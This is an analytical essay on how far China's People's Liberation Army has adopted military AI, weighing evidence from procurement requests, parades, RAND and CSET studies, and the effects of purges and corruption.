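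Several news reports presented the US intelligence finding that China has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 as a reversal. Fox News' *US intel finds no China plan invade Taiwan 2027 despite military buildup* contrasts it with the "Davidson Window", the period of danger that Admiral Philip Davidson, a US commander in the Pacific, warned of in 2021. The finding contradicts anyone who took 2027 for an invasion date, but not the Pentagon, because a government can order its military to be ready by a certain year without having decided to attack. The finding also applies to a fairly short period. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, mainly covers the coming year, and the agencies wrote only that there was no such plan "currently".

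### Could 2030 or 2035 apply to AI?

China has a dated plan for AI, but it is civilian. In July 2017, three months before the Party Congress, the government published a national AI development plan that aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the AI industry, so Chinese planners were able to set dates and figures for AI when they wanted to.

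Kania attaches the 2030 date to national leadership in AI innovation and does not give the PLA a deadline. Nor do Takagi, CNA or the Pentagon. The date could easily be mistaken for a PLA deadline because Kania's summary, in a report on military AI, mentions it in a sentence about "civilian and military development". Civilian progress would help the PLA, since the government wants the military to use private companies' technology, but China could lead the world in AI research in 2030 while most PLA units still used very little AI. The current five-year plan, which also ends in 2030, calls for an intelligentized military system, but its word "construct" and Xi's later "gradually" both count against reading that as a 2030 deadline.

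The published date that comes closest to a deadline for AI is 2035. Xi wants military theory and weaponry basically modernized by then, and Xu calls intelligentization the direction of modernization, so a PLA that made almost no use of AI in 2035 could hardly claim to have met the goal. But this is an inference, and the leadership would decide how much AI is enough, as with mechanization in 2020.

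The PLA may have stricter requirements that it hasn't published. It did not disclose the 2027 goal for about a year, and the 2026 plan calls for better statistics and evaluation of military development, which suggests that someone is measuring progress. China's published documents support a narrower reading, in which AI is an official direction for the PLA, to be pursued alongside the older work on equipment and networks, but has no deadline of its own, and the 2035 goal has not changed.

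## How far has intelligentization got?

By late 2026 the PLA was trying to buy AI for a very wide range of military tasks, and some units were using it for logistics, training and patrols. There was much less public evidence that AI had changed how regular units would fight. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) concluded that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because outsiders lack systematic and reliable information. The IISS, where Nouwens works, counts tanks, but there is no equivalent count for AI.

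Some kinds of evidence still prove more than others. For each kind, the table gives a hypothetical example from an artillery battalion meant to get targeting software, and shows how much evidence of that kind is public for the PLA as a whole.

| Kind of evidence | For the battalion | For the PLA by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | an article urges gunners to use such software | plentiful |
| Purchasing | a notice invites companies to supply it | plentiful |
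| Display | a command vehicle with the software drives past in a parade | plentiful for drones, but the software is invisible |
| Fielding | the battalion has the software and uses it routinely | some, mostly outside combat roles |
| Performance | the battalion hits more targets with it in a realistic exercise | very little |

Coverage in the military's newspaper, as well as Xi's speeches, is evidence that China intends to intelligentize its military. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to count articles about AI in the PLA Daily and found 967 in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The newspaper prints only what the military authorizes, so the leadership wants officers to think about AI, but the count doesn't measure whether they use it.

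### Purchasing

The best evidence on purchasing comes from *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs), which are public notices inviting companies to bid for a contract. The PLA published them in 2023 and 2024, about 375 a month on average. The researchers picked them out of a larger set of procurement documents with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

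The PLA asked for software that could help commanders assess a situation and choose targets, combine data from many sensors, find ships and submarines, defend networks, and make or detect deepfakes. Many requests seemed designed to offset American strengths at sea and in space. Most requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes and expected some to fail. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA presumably buys through less public channels.

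The figure of 9,000 includes more than AI itself, because CSET's definition of "AI-related" also covers data collection, virtual reality, smart manufacturing, and hardware that might support AI. The requests for routine network security seldom mentioned AI techniques. Some purchases may appear twice, because the dataset includes both announcements of planned purchases and tenders. CSET did not count the requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the total could include fifty requests for targeting software or a thousand. But the dataset also leaves out classified purchases, which may include the most important ones.

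An RFP also shows only what the buyer wanted. If one in ten of these requests led to a tool that a unit kept using, the PLA gained about 900 AI tools from two years of requests, but only about 90 if one in a hundred did. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell which figure is closer, and they say that measuring adoption was beyond the scope of their study.

Two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, published a follow-up in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for commercial language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025, for example, one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for tasks including translation, drafting documents and comparing images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA does not need to build its own models, because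 it can take advantage of the civilian industry's progress and download many of the best Chinese models.

McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some of it subject to American export controls. These requests show that some PLA units want American chips, although Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick can't say how many the PLA uses. The individual orders they describe are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 chips from the same series, according to the US Department of Defense. Sixteen are enough to run an existing model for research, but far too few to train a leading one.

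The most recent purchasing evidence is from November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese AI models. According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees cite records in which the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. They also report that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what the visitors discussed there.

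According to the headline, the PLA is "using" AI in cyber drills, but the procurement records show what the PLA wanted to buy. The article quotes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which also appear in a March 2025 procurement notice that McFaul and Bresnick describe. The House committees and CSET may therefore be relying on the same document. If so, the House report adds little independent confirmation on this point.

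The CSET team's boldest claim, made in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), is that "the PLA is delivering", though the team concedes that Chinese state media may exaggerate what new unmanned systems can do. Its first example is swarms of drones that can find and attack targets together, which the PLA "is developing" but has not necessarily delivered. In February, the team had written that it could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting AI. There is good evidence that the PLA is following up its rhetoric with money and contracts, but the procurement documents can't show that combat units have working systems.

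### Parades and air shows

At the Beijing parade on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. The PLA Daily highlighted the "unmanned intelligent forces". The parade is decent evidence that these machines exist, but viewers could learn little from it about their software, because a drone on the back of a truck looks the same whether it can choose its own route or needs a pilot for the whole flight.

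State media promoted the parade as a showcase for intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organization RAND, lists three examples that the People's Daily gave beforehand: unmanned combat systems, simulation to rehearse the parade, and AI to register and monitor equipment. The last two may be good uses of software, but they are far from what most people would imagine an intelligentized military to be.

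The Pentagon's December 2025 report is more informative because its analysts examined the sellers' claims. They found that China's defense industry was already delivering some AI capabilities to the PLA. At the November 2024 air show in Zhuhai, Chinese companies displayed swarm launchers and drones meant to accompany a stealth fighter. The Pentagon judged that the AI features were either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. Unmanned systems that companies advertised as using AI for navigation and coordination generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely, or give them extensive instructions.

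Companies at an air show have an incentive to exaggerate, so their modest advertising suggests that the drones' autonomy was limited. But the finding describes 2024. AI has improved quickly since then, and the drones in the PLA's 2025 Beijing parade may be more autonomous than those at Zhuhai, though the parade did not show whether they are.

### Use in regular units

The RAND study is the most useful source on what the PLA has fielded. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles that the PLA and affiliated researchers published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found reports from several regions of China about units using AI to manage logistics information, and many more about AI in education and simulated training. News coverage also described the use of AI and drones for search and patrol.

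For combat, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" and no concrete applications of AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, or to enable several unmanned systems to work together. For the artillery battalion, they found evidence that AI might help to track its shells, but not that it helps to choose targets.

Secrecy probably explains part of this difference, since the PLA has less reason to hide warehouse software than targeting software. But secrecy is unlikely to explain all of it, because the PLA likes to advertise its modernization and has published surprisingly explicit requests for proposals on sensitive subjects, including cyber and space operations. The lack of reported combat uses is therefore moderate evidence that there were few by mid-2025, and weaker evidence about late 2026.

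The PLA has also changed its organization. In April 2024 it created the Information Support Force, which runs its network information system, and in June 2025 it announced a university for that force, with majors in subjects such as big data and "intelligent vision". These changes commit people and money for the long term, but they are largely about informatization, and the university's graduates will take years to reach senior posts.

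There is little evidence of AI use in real operations outside cyber. The Pentagon reports that by 2024 hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had used AI to study target networks, deceive people into giving them access, and refine their commands. These hackers may not belong to the PLA, and the Pentagon doesn't estimate how much the AI helped. Still, it makes sense that hackers would adopt AI before artillery units, because a hacker can use a new commercial model the day it comes out, while an artillery battalion first needs drones, data links and months of training.

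### What Chinese authors think is missing

The PLA's own researchers see several obstacles to using AI in combat. The most basic is a shortage of realistic data. A model that identifies submarines needs many examples of how submarines sound in different waters, but sensors collect few. The researchers also lack data on complex air combat. They propose collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data, and designing algorithms that learn from small samples.

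China's civilian data is only a partial solution. Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reports that in August 2026 a US congressional advisory body argued that China was turning data into a strategic national asset, which could give it an advantage over the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition". Civilian data would help with language, faces, roads and warehouses, but much less with recognizing a particular warship's radar. The CSET team, which is generally impressed by the PLA's progress, points out in Foreign Affairs that the PLA lacks many of the specialized military data sets it needs.

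Officers' skills are another obstacle. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that users must understand AI's limits and establish who is accountable, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it recommends. PLA researchers have proposed standard courses, a library of worked examples, and sending personnel to civilian construction projects that already use AI, which suggests that many officers did not yet have the skills they needed.

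Chinese authors also worry that AI will create new weaknesses. An enemy could feed false signals to the software, exploit a hidden flaw in it, or attack the computing centers and power plants it depends on. The software could also fail on its own, by generating false information or by steering commanders away from options it had not evaluated. For the artillery battalion, the danger is that an officer who has accepted a hundred good suggestions will also accept one that targets a decoy.

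Some of these problems have probably eased since mid-2025, when the RAND review ends. The House committees described Chinese models in November 2026 as having "near-frontier performance", and a PLA unit can now download much better software than most of these authors had when they wrote. But better general models do not supply missing sonar recordings or train a battalion's officers. The models also need computing power, and the Pentagon found that in 2024 China's AI industry was still short of advanced chips, although companies were stockpiling them, evading export controls and developing alternatives.

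The hardest goal is AI that helps command a whole battle. Nouwens found that PLA researchers regard this as the next major development after unmanned systems, but a distant one. They worry about data and talent, as well as bias, reliability and political risk. RAND similarly found that AI for faster combat decisions was still mostly theoretical.

### Weaknesses in command and joint operations

AI will help the PLA to fight only if the PLA's organization works. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report published in November (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), examines the PLA's weaknesses, partly through interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other places who had dealt with it directly. The interviews are some of the closest evidence available on the PLA's performance, though the interviewees observed it in peacetime and from the outside.

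The weakness most relevant to AI is dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. Jones and colleagues expect that the PLA could have serious trouble with it in a war. It is also one of the main tasks that PLA writers want AI to speed up, so its listing as a weakness in late 2026 suggests that AI targeting does not yet work well across the force. This is only indirect evidence, because Jones and colleagues judged the PLA's overall ability and did not test its software.

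They also expect problems with joint operations and with the PLA's dual command system, in which a military commander shares authority with a political commissar. If an air force drone spots a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes, software might identify it in seconds and pass the location to the army's artillery battalion. But if the two services then need eight minutes to agree on who may fire, and the commander and commissar need another five, the launcher will be gone. Faster software would save little of that time.

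Jones and colleagues studied the PLA's weaknesses to balance other work that concentrates on its strengths, so their list is not an overall assessment. They also write that China has improved its capabilities and competence "almost across the board", and that any military, including America's, would struggle in a war with another major power.

### Corruption and the purges

Corruption could harm AI in a way it would not harm a simpler weapon. Jones and colleagues warn of falsified training certificates, proficiency reports and maintenance records. A mechanic who knows that the maintenance records are false can inspect the gun instead, but software trained on them to predict breakdowns would make wrong predictions, and it might take some time for anyone to notice.

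Xi's campaign against corruption and disloyalty has removed many senior officers. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By Lim's count, this left only one of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, Zhang Shengmin. He made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Jones and colleagues think the purges would probably reduce combat effectiveness, and find it unclear whether the replacements are good commanders or merely loyal.

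The purges could slow intelligentization or speed it up. New commanders may take years to learn their jobs, and officers who fear investigation may avoid signing contracts or reporting that an expensive system has failed. But leaders who distrust their officers have more reason to want software that can advise or check them. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of the PLA's competence. Nouwens and the CSET team suggest that the leadership may turn to AI to make up for disloyal or inexperienced commanders.

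This is a plausible account of what Xi wants, but official policy does not endorse it. The PLA Daily repeatedly says that human commanders make the final decision. Lim found 45 articles asserting this in 2018 and 153 in 2025, an increase roughly in line with the growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI in command. Even if Xi wants AI to substitute for good officers, a PLA that has lost many experienced commanders would find it harder to test such a system, because they are the people best able to tell whether its advice is any good.

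The strongest evidence against the pessimists is the Pentagon's judgment that the PLA was still making "steady progress" toward its 2027 goals. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, sums up the main theme as "simultaneous disruption and progress". The department reached its judgment after extensive purges and investigations in both the military and the defense industry, so the PLA has evidently been able to absorb a good deal of turmoil.

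However, the Pentagon released its report on 23 December 2025, a month before the announcement about Zhang and Liu, so it could not cover the most serious purge. In April 2026 The Washington Times reported that China's rapid military buildup was continuing despite the removal of senior leaders, which is some evidence that the January purge did not stop it either. Building missiles and ships depends mainly on factories and budgets, but getting units to use AI well depends much more on commanders, so the purges are most likely to slow that part of modernization.
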